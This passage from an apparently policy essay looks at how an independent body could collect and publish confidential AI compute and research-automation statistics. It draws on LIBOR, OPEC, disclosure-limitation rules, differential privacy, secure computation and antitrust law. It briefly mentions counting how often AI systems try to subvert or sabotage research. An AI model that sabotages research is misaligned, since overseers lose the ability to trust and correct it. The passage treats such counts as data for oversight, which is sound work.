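Moving the rate far was hard, but even a tiny change could be profitable. If a bank lowered its answer by 0.04 percentage points and stayed among the middle eight, the average would fall by 0.005 points, which would be worth $125,000 on a contract covering $10 billion for three months. Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the answers to raise or lower them slightly, and some also recruited people at other banks.

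During the financial crisis, banks had a second reason to distort their answers. LIBOR's administrators published each bank's answer under its name the same day, and a high answer suggested that other banks thought the bank was in trouble. After journalists commented on Barclays' high answers in 2007, its managers told staff to submit lower ones. Leaving out the highest and lowest answers offers little protection when many banks distort theirs in the same direction.

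Secrecy might therefore have made these answers more honest. In 2012, a British review recommended delaying publication of each bank's answers by three months. AI developers would have a similar reason to adjust their figures if those figures were public. A company about to sell shares might exaggerate how much research its AI systems do, but it would gain little by exaggerating to a body that published only an industry total.

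Britain also made it a crime to deliberately mislead people to influence LIBOR, and regulators fined banks billions of dollars. But this left the main weakness, which was that even an honest answer was often a guess because banks had almost stopped making some of the loans they were asked about.

Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates based on actual transactions. The main dollar replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans backed by US government debt. These loans come to more than a trillion dollars a day, so a bank would have to make a great many at a false price to move the rate. Banks stopped submitting answers for dollar LIBOR in June 2023.

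The new rate measures something slightly different. LIBOR included the risk that a bank would fail, which a rate for loans backed by government debt mostly leaves out. An AI data body would face the same choice. It can verify how many chip-hours went to experiments that AI systems designed, but that count doesn't show how much faster research went as a result. Staff could estimate the speedup in a survey, but their answers would be guesses. The body could publish both if it clearly labeled the chip-hours as a measurement and the survey answers as opinion.

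### OPEC's outside estimates

OPEC, the oil exporters' group, doesn't rely on its members' own production figures. To support the price of oil, it limits how much each member may produce. Each member has a reason to report less than it produces, because it would like to sell more while the others cut production.

OPEC judges whether members are keeping to their production limits by using estimates from outside organisations, which it calls secondary sources. These have included specialist news agencies and consultancies that track tankers and talk to traders. OPEC publishes the average of their estimates in its monthly report, alongside the figures that members supply. A member may sometimes want a high figure. In 2016, when OPEC was about to use the outside estimates as the starting point for new limits, Iraq complained that the estimates of its output were too low.

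OPEC and its partners also decide which outside sources to use. In March 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly oil-importing countries, and brought in two consultancies. Saudi Arabia had openly criticized the IEA's views on future oil demand. In 2025 OPEC and its partners dropped the EIA as well. They may have had good technical reasons, but they didn't explain them in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

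Changing the sources can change the result even if every remaining source is honest. Suppose five sources estimate a country's output at 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 million barrels a day, and a sixth estimates it at 11.0. The average is 10.33 with the sixth source and 10.20 without it. If the country's limit were 10.25, dropping that source would change the finding from violation to compliance.

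An AI data body could use outside estimates such as Epoch AI's, but its statisticians should choose them, and developers should have no vote. If the body dropped a source, it could publish its reason and the results with and without that source. It should also check that the estimates are independent of what developers disclose. Epoch's figure for OpenAI, for example, starts from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed. If OpenAI had overstated that capacity both in public and on its return to the body, Epoch's figure would agree with the return and both would be wrong.

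### Checking an AI company's return

Outside records that could reveal a careless return could also reveal a false one. In the earlier invented example, Company C used 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations for all its model development in one quarter. Suppose each of its chips had a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and averaged 40% of that. The table shows what other records should contain, using Epoch's estimate of 1,450 watts per chip and an invented price of $2 per chip per hour.

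| Record | What it should show for the quarter | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | About 231,000 chips running all the time | What the chips were doing |
| Electricity bills | About 725 million kilowatt-hours | Which tenant or task used the power |
| Cloud bills | 500 million chip-hours, costing $1 billion | Chips that the company owns |

Suppose C reported 5.0 instead of 7.2, leaving out the 2.2 used by the large unreleased model. C could claim that its customers had used the roughly 153 million chip-hours this training took, and the body could not disprove this from the bills. The body should therefore ask each company to itemize all its chip time, including time spent serving customers and idle time. The items would have to add up to the billed total, and the body could compare the time attributed to customers with the number of tokens C had charged them for.

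The body would need the company's cooperation to get the records. Form EIA-872 might eventually contain the electricity use of C's data centres, but CIPSEA would stop the EIA from giving individual returns to a private body to check C's figures unless the respondents consented. The body's contract with each developer could require cloud providers, electricity suppliers and chip sellers to confirm the totals directly to the body, so that the developer couldn't edit the bills first.

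Bills can't show whether a job was training or customer service, so auditors would have to look at some of the logs. They could pick 60 random chip-hours and look up the job that was running in each. If C had hidden a training run that used 5% of all chip-hours, they would have about a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A random sample of 60 jobs would almost certainly miss it if it were one job among 100,000. Auditors would still have to recognise the job as training, and the list of chip-hours would have to be complete, which the bills can help them check.

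The same approach could test figures on how much AI research is automated, which can't be checked against electricity bills. If a company reported that AI led 26% of its research tasks, auditors could draw 400 tasks at random and rate them independently. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, enough to catch a large exaggeration but not a small one. The auditors and the company might also disagree because they read the definition differently, so they should first agree on how to rate some practice cases.

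The less likely a company is to be caught lying, the larger the fine needed to deter it. If a false report would earn a company $50 million and it had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make lying unprofitable. If audits raised that chance to 80%, a fine of $63 million would be enough. American census law allows fines of only $500 for a company that refuses to answer and $10,000 for one that deliberately lies. *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would instead scale penalties to a data centre's size and how long it fails to report.

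A body that punished false returns would need a narrow exception to the statistical-use rule. A court could use a return to decide whether the company had lied in it, but not to punish anything else the return revealed. A private body couldn't impose fines outside its contracts, but it could publish a list of developers that had filed on time and passed an audit, without revealing their figures. KERA News reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, planned a similar report card on deficient responses that would keep the answers confidential.

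Employees may notice false figures long before auditors do. In April 2008 a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank wasn't submitting an honest LIBOR rate. The New York Fed sent the Bank of England recommendations for reform, but Barclays didn't pay its first penalty for this until 2012. An AI data body would have to follow up on employees' warnings as well as open a hotline for them. Its charter could require it to check a credible warning against the company's records within a fixed time and tell its outside reviewers what it found. Its contracts could forbid developers to punish employees who warn it about false figures. The staff who prepare a company's figures should not work for the executives who present the company to investors.

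Whistleblowers may be easy to identify in such a small industry. Only a few people at a developer may know that a certain training run is missing from its return, so a question about that run could reveal who reported the omission. The body could hide the source by including the run in a routine audit that also covers several dozen others.

Some AI companies already let outsiders examine them, as Anthropic did with METR. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI companies, had a pilot with Google DeepMind in 2026. Pilots like this can show which records exist and how long an audit takes. They are a weaker test of whether an audit would catch a lie, because a company with something to hide wouldn't volunteer. A developer and the auditors' managers could make the test harder by planting false entries in a practice return and counting how many the auditors find.

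## Can totals be published without exposing any one company?

A developer that trusts the body to protect the data it submits may still worry that a rival could work out its figure from the published total. Statistical offices have rules for deciding when a total is safe to publish. These rules are easy to satisfy in an industry with hundreds of companies, but there are only about five frontier developers.

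Suppose five developers, Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, used 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units of training compute last quarter, for a total of 100. When the body publishes the total, Birch can subtract its own 30 and learn that the other four together used 70, so Ash used at most 70. Whether the total is safe depends on how much closer Birch can get to Ash's true figure.

### Four rules for a safe total

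The table gives the main rules from an American government manual, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), and from *Magnitude tabular data*, part of a European handbook. X is the total, N is the number of companies, and x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest returns.

| Rule | The total is unsafe if | Result for the example |
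|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | N < 3 | 5 companies: safe |
| Dominance | The n largest returns exceed k% of X | With n = 2 and k = 80, 70 is below 80: safe |
| p-percent | X − x₁ − x₂ < p% of x₁ | With p = 15, 30 is above 6: safe |
| pq | q% of (X − x₁ − x₂) < p% of x₁ | With p = 15 and q = 10, 3 is below 6: unsafe |

Requiring a minimum number of companies in each total prevents exact disclosure. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. But the rule ignores the size of each company's figure, so a total for 51 companies would pass even if one company accounted for 99% of it and its figure was almost the same as the total.

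The dominance rule catches that case. According to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a chapter of the American manual, the Economic Research Service in the US Department of Agriculture published a figure only if each respondent made up less than 60% of it. A limit on the largest company alone can still fail. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, a total of 100,000 includes returns of 50,000 and 49,000, so it passes a 90% limit. But the second-largest company can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the largest has at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

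The p-percent rule tests for this directly. The second-largest company can make the best estimate of the largest company's figure because it can subtract the most from the total. Birch's upper estimate for Ash is 70, which is too high by 30, the sum of the three smallest returns. With p set at 15, the estimate must be off by at least 6, which is 15% of Ash's 40, so the total passes easily.

However, the p-percent rule assumes that Birch knows very little about the three smaller companies. The pq rule allows for prior knowledge, with q measuring how closely outsiders can already estimate those companies. If Birch knows their combined compute to within 10% (q = 10), it can put that figure between 27 and 33, and so Ash between 37 and 43. Ash's protection falls from 30 to 3, and the total fails the test. In this example, the total becomes unsafe once q drops below 20.

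The real industry may be somewhat safer, since Epoch AI's outside estimates suggest that the developers are closer in size and that outsiders know the smaller three's figures only to within about a quarter. But some people know much more than Epoch does. *Methods for Tabular Data*, another chapter of the American manual, extends the p-percent rule to respondents who pool their figures. If Birch, Cedar and Dogwood did so, only Elm's 5 units would hide Ash's figure, and the rule requires 6. Even if the three companies didn't share their figures, a cloud provider that rents chips to all of them might know enough to make the same calculation.

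Developers can also expose each other by publishing their own figures. Suppose the body publishes the average share of research that AI leads at the five companies, and four of them have already announced their own figures. Anyone can then calculate the fifth. The body could require developers to tell it about such announcements in advance, and test again whether the average would expose any company before releasing it.

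Both manuals tell agencies to keep the value of p secret. *Methods for Tabular Data* gives an example in which a reader uses the rest of a table to deduce that a withheld figure lies between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows that the agency protects such figures by exactly 20% either way, they can work out that the figure is exactly 100. An AI data body would therefore have to make an exception to its policy of publishing its methods. It could name the rule it uses and let outside reviewers check the value of p under an oath of secrecy.

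### How subtraction reveals a company

A total that is safe on its own can expose a company's figure when the body publishes other figures beside it. Legislators might ask for separate totals for developers that own their chips and those that rent them. If Ash and Cedar are the two owners, with 55 units between them, Ash can subtract its own 40 and learn that Cedar used 15. Any other split of the five companies into two groups would also fail, because one group would have fewer than three members.

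A breakdown by activity is more promising because all five companies can contribute to every line, but one company may dominate a line. Suppose experiments designed by AI used 12 units, of which Ash used 10, Birch 1 and the other three 1 between them. Birch could subtract its own unit from the total and estimate Ash's use at 11, which is only 1 unit too high. The p-percent rule requires an error of at least 1.5 units.

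The body could withhold that line, but readers could recover it by subtracting the other lines from the total. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, an industry's published total is 56,600 and two of its three branches have 47,600 and 8,002, so the withheld branch must have 998. Staff would therefore have to withhold a second line, even though it would be safe to publish on its own. In the compute table, the public would lose both that second line and the figure on AI-designed experiments, which would be better evidence about the automation of research than most of the other figures.

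Changes over time cause a similar problem. Suppose the total rises from 100 to 120 the next quarter, with Ash up by 16, Birch by 2, Cedar and Dogwood by 1 each, and Elm unchanged. The new total passes the p-percent rule. But if Birch knows that no company cut back, it can subtract its own 2 from the increase of 20 and estimate that Ash grew by at most 18, which is only 12.5% above the true figure. If newspapers have reported that Ash opened a large data centre, Birch will also know which rival accounts for most of the increase. The body should therefore test the change in the total as well as the total itself.

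Suppose a sixth company, Fir, also reports that quarter and used 8 units, bringing the total to 128. If the body also published the growth of the original five companies alone, which is 20%, anyone could calculate that those five used 120 units and Fir used 8. If the body rounded the growth rate to the nearest five percentage points, readers could tell only that Fir used between 5.5 and 10.5 units. The body could also wait to add new companies until at least three had qualified.

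### Ways to protect the total

The next table shows how several remedies would work in the first quarter, when the total was 100 and Birch knew the smaller three companies' combined compute to within 10%. The wider total includes another 30 units from smaller companies, an amount Birch also knew to within 10%.

| Remedy | What Birch could work out about Ash | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 to 43 | – |
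| Withhold the total | Nothing new | The public learns nothing |
| Publish a range of 95 to 105 | 32 to 48 | Small changes disappear |
| Round to the nearest 10 | 32 to 48 | Small changes disappear |
| Publish only an index | Little, until somebody learns one quarter's total | Readers don't know the amount of compute |
| Wait a year | 37 to 43, a year late | The figure is old when it appears |
| Cover more companies | 34 to 46 | The total no longer describes only frontier developers |
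| Get consent from Ash and Birch | 37 to 43, with permission | Either could withdraw |

Rounding probably offers the best trade-off between protecting companies and informing readers. The industry total may be growing by about 41% a quarter, and readers could see that growth even in a figure rounded to the nearest 10. Rounding would be a poor choice for unemployment, where a change of half a percentage point matters. It also protects less when the true total is near the edge of a range. If the total were 104, it would be published as 100, and readers would know that it was at most 105, so staff would still have to check the result each quarter.

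Ranges have the same effect when the body fixes their boundaries in advance. If it centered each range on the true total, anyone could find the total by taking the midpoint. *Magnitude tabular data* describes a method of publishing ranges in place of withheld figures, but no office had adopted it when the paper was written, partly because most users seem to prefer exact numbers.

The body could publish an index that sets the first quarter's total at 100 and shows later totals relative to it. Birch could not subtract its own compute from an index number, because it wouldn't know how much compute one index point represented. That protection would end for every quarter if a reliable estimate of any single quarter's total became public. An index would suit an investor interested in growth, but not an electricity planner who needs to know the amount of compute.

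Publishing a total late reveals just as much about a company's past, but the information is less valuable by then. If Ash's compute doubles every six months, a year-old figure is only a quarter of the current one. The same rapid growth makes old totals less useful to the public.

Adding companies to the total works best when outsiders know little about them. In the table, protecting Ash took 30 extra units because Birch knew the new companies' figures to within 10%. If Birch knew them only to within 50%, 6 units would be enough. The body could include smaller developers, but it would then need to explain that the total covers more than the frontier.

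Consent has worked for American farm statistics. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* reports that, as of 2005, the National Agricultural Statistics Service could publish some otherwise unsafe estimates if every respondent at risk agreed. Respondents could revoke their agreement, and the service renewed it every five years. The service didn't allow such agreements in its Census of Agriculture. In the compute example, the total would newly expose only Ash's and Birch's figures, so the body would need only those two companies' consent. It should ask before the quarter begins, so that a company can't refuse just because the figure is embarrassing.

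In 2005, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed in the Federal Register to publish data from some energy surveys without the usual rules for protecting individual companies' figures. So few companies dominated these markets that the rules would have removed much of what users needed. The EIA invited comments and warned respondents that, if it went ahead, a knowledgeable person might be able to estimate their figures. A compute body could be equally frank, but companies can withdraw from a voluntary survey, whereas the EIA had the power to make its surveys mandatory.

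### Why random noise doesn't work for five companies

Differential privacy limits what a reader can learn about one respondent from a published figure, whatever else the reader knows. Staff add a random number, called noise, to the true figure. They set the amount of noise so that changing one respondent's answer could make any particular published result at most e^ε times more or less likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and at ε = 1 the maximum factor is about 2.7.

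The usual method for a total draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The average size of the noise, ignoring its sign, is

average noise = D ÷ ε

where D is the most that one respondent could change the total. For a count of people, D is 1, so noise hardly affects the count for a city. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy in its 2020 census.

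For compute, D is the largest return the body allows. Staff have to set this limit without looking at the returns, so suppose they choose 50 units. At ε = 1, the average size of the noise is then 50 units, half the true total. The noise would be larger than the true total of 100 units in about one of every seven quarters, and the published total would be negative in about one of every 15.

The body could reduce the average noise to 5 units by setting ε at 10. But one company's return could then make a result about 22,000 times more likely, which would give companies little privacy. The privacy loss also adds up with each release, so a year of quarterly totals at ε = 1 has a combined ε of 4.

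A weaker guarantee might be useful, with noise that hides only differences of up to 15% in a company's return. Such a difference could move the total by at most 7.5 units, so the noise would average 7.5 units at ε = 1. That is tolerable for such a fast-growing total, but rounding gives similar protection in this example and is much easier to explain.

### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Companies may also want to hide their figures from the body itself, and secure multiparty computation lets them do so. In one simple method, each company splits its figure into two random-looking parts and sends each part to a different office. All the sums wrap around to zero at 1,000, as the hours on a clock do at 12.

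| Company | True figure | Part sent to office 1 | Part sent to office 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 612 | 428 |
| Birch | 30 | 275 | 755 |
| Cedar | 15 | 903 | 112 |
| Dogwood | 10 | 88 | 922 |
| Elm | 5 | 540 | 465 |
| **Sum, starting again at 1,000** | **100** | **418** | **682** |

Ash picked 612 at random, then chose 428 because the two add up to 1,040, which counts as 40. Office 1 sees only 612, which would be just as likely if Ash's true figure were 5 or 300. Each office adds up the parts it receives, and the two announce 418 and 682. Together these make 1,100, which counts as 100. Neither office learns any company's figure unless the two cheat by comparing parts.

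Boston employers used the same principle to study the wage gap between women and men. Many were willing to help the Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between employers and the city, but didn't want to hand over their payroll data. Computer scientists at Boston University built a system that masked the figures before they left each employer's computer, so neither the university nor the council could read them alone. In 2016, 69 employers with more than 112,000 workers took part. The results showed that women earned roughly three-quarters as much as men on average.

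The Boston study had far more participants than a compute survey would have, so its averages revealed much less about each one. Secure computation protects the inputs but doesn't change the result, so Birch could still subtract 30 from a securely calculated total of 100. The companies would still need the pq rule, though they could program the system to apply it and withhold an unsafe total.

Secure computation also makes mistakes harder to find, because staff can't see individual returns. They wouldn't notice if a company entered its compute in the wrong unit. The system could reject returns outside a set range, and each company could lock in a signed copy of its return for auditors to open later. The body could use secure computation only for the most sensitive questions, such as how many times a company has caught AI systems trying to subvert research, and collect ordinary compute returns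 directly.

### How a total could help companies collude

A published total may help companies collude even if it reveals no single company's figure. Suppose the five developers agree to limit their computing capacity so they can charge more. Each would profit by cheating while the others kept to the deal. If the published total stays at 100, they can all see that nobody has cheated on a large scale. If it rises to 120, they know that somebody has, and can threaten to abandon the deal. That threat makes the agreement easier to keep, even though the total doesn't identify who cheated.

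Publishing figures can reduce competition even when it is meant to increase it. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual concrete firms charged, hoping that buyers would shop around. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and economists who studied the case thought that firms had used the figures to avoid competing. An industry total would be less dangerous than the individual prices that the authority published.

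Some AI companies have openly asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from US antitrust (competition) law so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests that it suspected them of trying to keep out new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and an exemption.

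Whether safety cooperation needs an antitrust exemption is still disputed. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel. A compute total could help enforce either kind of agreement, so the body should stay out of any negotiations over a slowdown. Otherwise, an investigator might reasonably treat its survey as part of the deal.

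### The old American safety zone

Companies once had a fairly clear American test for sharing data. The Justice Department and the FTC wrote it in the 1990s for health care, but lawyers applied it in other industries too. Under normal circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a survey of prices or costs if:

- a third party ran it
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five companies contributed to each figure
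- no company accounted for more than 25% of a figure
- readers could not identify any company's data.

The five-company total fails this test. It has just enough contributors, and an independent body could run the survey and wait three months to publish. But Ash accounts for 40% of the total and Birch for 30%. The total would have to reach 160 before Ash's share fell to 25%, so the body would need another 60 units from other companies, twice what it needed to pass the pq rule. The total also fails the last condition if readers already know the smaller companies well.

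A survey that failed the test got no advance assurance from the agencies, but failing did not make it illegal. Both agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. The Justice Department official who had previewed the decision called the guidance outdated, according to Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026).

### The law now

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance, and the Justice Department listed information and data sharing as a possible subject. The agencies were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). For now, a survey has no numerical safe harbour, and its legality depends on its likely effects on competition.

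The antitrust case against Agri Stats is the best recent guide. Agri Stats collected prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems, then sold detailed reports to the processors. Restaurants and grocery chains could not buy them. The Justice Department sued in 2023 and six states joined, alleging that the reports helped processors raise prices and restrict output. Such a case is rare, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Authorities usually treat an exchange of information as evidence of a price-fixing agreement, but here they challenged the exchange itself.

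Agri Stats replied that there was no statistical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, but the judge refused to end the case on that ground. The two sides proposed a settlement in May 2026. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* sets out the main terms:

- Agri Stats would stop reporting production, cost and labour data for individual companies or facilities.
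- Its data would be at least 45 days old on average, or at least 90 days old if they reflected production decisions.
- Buyers of meat could purchase the reports on fair terms.
- A court-appointed monitor would watch the company for seven years.

A compute total would satisfy much of the settlement. It would contain no company's own figure, and customers would get it when developers did. If the body waited 90 days after each quarter, even the newest data would be old enough. But the settlement also forbids Agri Stats to reveal how many companies contributed to a figure, and everyone would know how many frontier developers there are. The settlement binds only Agri Stats, which admitted nothing, and no court decided whether its reports broke the law.

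The Justice Department has also warned that aggregate data can cause concern if they are detailed, recent or open to reverse calculation, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Settlement With Agri Stats And Recent Speech Signal Heightened Scrutiny*. A total that fails the pq rule is open to reverse calculation, so statisticians and competition lawyers would want many of the same changes, such as wider coverage and older data.

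European law takes a similar approach. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat truly aggregated data as much less risky than individual data, but don't set a number of companies that makes an exchange safe. Markets with very few competitors need more care. In 1992 the Commission prohibited an exchange of sales data among tractor makers in Britain, where four companies had about 80% of the market. The makers hadn't exchanged prices, but each could see how much its rivals sold and where. European courts upheld the decision.

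An American body run by a private organisation could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop a state or a private customer from suing. To reduce that risk, the body could avoid asking about future plans and prices, forbid developers to discuss their submissions with each other, and publish to everyone at once.

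### National security objections

Governments may object to publishing a total even if it satisfies both statisticians and competition lawyers. A foreign government could use it to see how fast another country's AI industry was growing, or whether export controls on chips had slowed that growth. A total showing how much AI research is automated might be even more sensitive, because a rival state that saw a sudden rise could decide it had to catch up quickly.

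One reply is that rival governments can already make good estimates by watching data centres from satellites and following chip sales, as private researchers do. In the Second World War, ordinary Allied intelligence put German production at about 1,400 tanks a month from mid-1940 to late 1942. Statisticians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate 246, and German records later showed 245. Keeping a compute total secret might therefore hide it more effectively from a government's own citizens than from a foreign intelligence service.

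Secrecy can also make a rival assume the worst. In the late 1950s, American forecasts suggested that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of launchers at between 10 and 25, but the United States had already expanded its own missile programme. A published total could calm a similar fear about AI if it were lower than a rival expected and the rival believed it, but a higher total could just as easily increase the fear.

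These replies are fairly strong for a national total of past compute but weaker for detailed figures. A regional breakdown could help an attacker choose a data centre, and a breakdown of security failures could show which kinds of attack work. The body should also leave compute for secret military projects out of the total, as long as it says so in its notes.

Before any figures are known, the body could agree with the government on which kinds it will never publish. The government might want to review each total before publication, but that would give its officials early access and a chance to block the figure for political reasons.

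## Who should run the body?

A body outside government can more easily refuse officials who want to review a total before publication. But it can't compel a company to answer, and a court could order it to hand over companies' answers. Each of the five options in the table has a weakness of this kind. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried any of these options for AI data.

| Home | Power to make companies answer | Independence from government | Independence from companies | Technical skill in AI | Time to a first figure | Companies' fear of enforcement |
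|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Weak | About a year | Low |
| Regulator or AI institute | Strong with a law, none without | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Months | High |
| Industry-funded body | Only over members, unless a law adds more | Fairly strong | Weak | Strong | Months | Low, unless it also regulates |
| Non-profit | None | Fairly strong | Depends on its funders | Moderate to strong | Months | Low to moderate |
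| International organisation | Only through member countries | Depends on the largest members | Fairly strong | Weak at first | Years | Moderate |

### A statistical agency

The Census Bureau would be the obvious American choice. It already surveys businesses about AI, and the law keeps regulators from seeing the responses it collects. It may already have the power to require developers to answer a survey, though a company could challenge that in court.

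The Census Bureau would probably start slowly. An American agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), usually after two rounds of public comment. A survey of just five developers would probably need approval too, because OMB's rules presume that a survey of all or most of an industry reaches ten. The Bureau can move faster in an emergency. In April 2020, weeks after the first lockdowns, it began asking households how they were coping with the pandemic, but fewer than one in 20 of the households it contacted replied in the first week.

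The Bureau also has few people who can read a training log. It could borrow some, because American law lets a statistical agency swear in outside experts, who then face the same penalties for leaks as its own staff. Borrowing an expert has worked before. In 1932 the US Senate asked the Commerce Department to estimate national income since 1929. The department made little progress until it borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit that had worked on such estimates for years. His report, published in January 1934, showed that income had fallen by about half in three years. The department has published national income figures ever since.

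A developer's lawyers might still worry because the Bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. In June 2026, the department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The Bureau could not lawfully have handed over a developer's return to support the restriction.

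However, Congress can change the law. In 1942 it lifted the confidentiality of census data for the duration of the war, and the next year the Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC. Officials would want the developers' returns most in an emergency involving AI. The Bureau couldn't rule out a similar change in the law, but deleting old returns would limit how much it could be made to hand over.

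### A regulator or AI institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, has the skills that the Census Bureau lacks. It tests models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements with developers, so its staff already know the companies and their systems. It could probably send out a questionnaire within weeks. But as of May 2026 it had no permanent legal standing, and one director had left within days of starting. A Commerce Secretary could end its survey without asking Congress, perhaps before it had collected enough quarters of data to show a trend.

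Congress may give CAISI a firmer footing, but the powers that came with it would make CAISI less suited to publishing statistics. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. It would let CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models gain capabilities, or on the inputs to building them, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Suppose CAISI used these powers to require that AI lead no more than half of a company's research. A developer whose true figure was 55% would risk an order to slow down if it reported honestly, and could avoid one by reporting 48% unless somebody checked.

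Companies may also fear being targeted by officials when they have broken no rules. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a government with wide discretion over AI models will use it arbitrarily, and could censor companies whose models produce content it dislikes. Cato is a libertarian think tank and tends to distrust regulators, but a developer out of favour with the White House might well agree. A hostile official could learn how much compute a company needed and what it was using it for, even from an accurate return that showed nothing illegal.

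New York has given its AI office a clearer legal basis, but has made it an overseer from the start. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will implement the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, from 1 January 2027. According to the news site The Paypers, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DIGIT will work with a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety plans. New York may therefore have both legal power and technical skill, but a developer that shared its figures with DIGIT would be giving them to the office that judges whether the developer has obeyed the law.

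### A body that the industry pays for

In 1986 chip makers set up World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a member-owned non-profit, to count their own sales. Members report their sales by product and region each month and get detailed market totals in return. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, publishes the headline figure, which investors and governments use as a standard measure of chip sales.

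Members of an industry body report their figures because they want to see the totals. A chip maker whose sales rose by 10% needs to know whether the market rose by 5% or 20%. AI developers would probably like to make the same comparison for compute, so an industry body might get good data from them without any legal power to require it.

But WSTS can't make companies stay. Intel and AMD reportedly stopped taking part in 2012. Between them they made nearly all the processors for personal computers, so if only one had left, a total for those chips would have come close to revealing the other's sales. A group of five developers would be just as vulnerable to this, because one departure could make it unsafe for the others to remain.

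An industry body could also publish accurate figures for years without covering the subjects that the public most wants to know about. Chip sales eventually show up in audited accounts, and chipmakers gain from knowing the total. AI companies would gain much less from a published count of how often AI systems sabotage research, and might all prefer that nobody collected it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger kind of industry-funded body on 14 July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models for up to 30 days of testing before release, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deploying models in the United States.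 Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposal, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

The body Hassabis designed would test models, but FINRA also produces statistics. Brokers have to report their trades in US government bonds to FINRA, and since 2020 it has published total trading volumes from those reports. It uses the same reports to look for misconduct. Brokers would find it hard to lie, partly because a trade often has a broker on each side, and both must report it. If their prices differ, FINRA knows that one of them is wrong. A developer's experiments involve no second party, so the body couldn't check a developer's reports this way.

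The main criticism of Hassabis's plan is that the companies would pay the body that judged them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to avoid the problem by giving public members more seats on its board than industry members. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this safeguard may not last, because the public members' interests can shift. For instance, a professor with no ties to AI companies could join the board and later accept research money from one.

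This criticism applies less to an industry total than to a safety test, because a total does not rank companies against each other. It still matters when all five companies want the same answer. For example, they might all favour a definition of automated research that left out their most sensitive work, and nobody representing the industry would object.

### A non-profit

A non-profit could start quickly and pay engineers more than a government can. The Health Care Cost Institute, founded in the United States in 2011, shows how well a non-profit can work when companies keep important facts secret. Health insurers have usually treated the prices they pay each hospital as confidential, but several of the largest sent the institute their claims, with patients' identities removed. The institute published average prices and spending across the insurers and let researchers study the data. One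 team found that hospitals charged very different prices for the same procedure.

In 2019 UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, announced that it would stop supplying data. The institute later replaced some of the lost data with data from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans, which was possible because America has many health insurers. If the largest of five frontier developers left, no other company could take its place.

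The companies that supplied the institute's data also helped to pay for it. A non-profit for AI data would need to avoid taking money from the companies it collects data from, and to publish the terms of every grant. The dispute over OpenAI's undisclosed funding of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test showed why. Even then, the non-profit would rely on companies choosing to supply data, and its staff might hesitate to publish an embarrassing total if they thought a company would stop reporting the next quarter.

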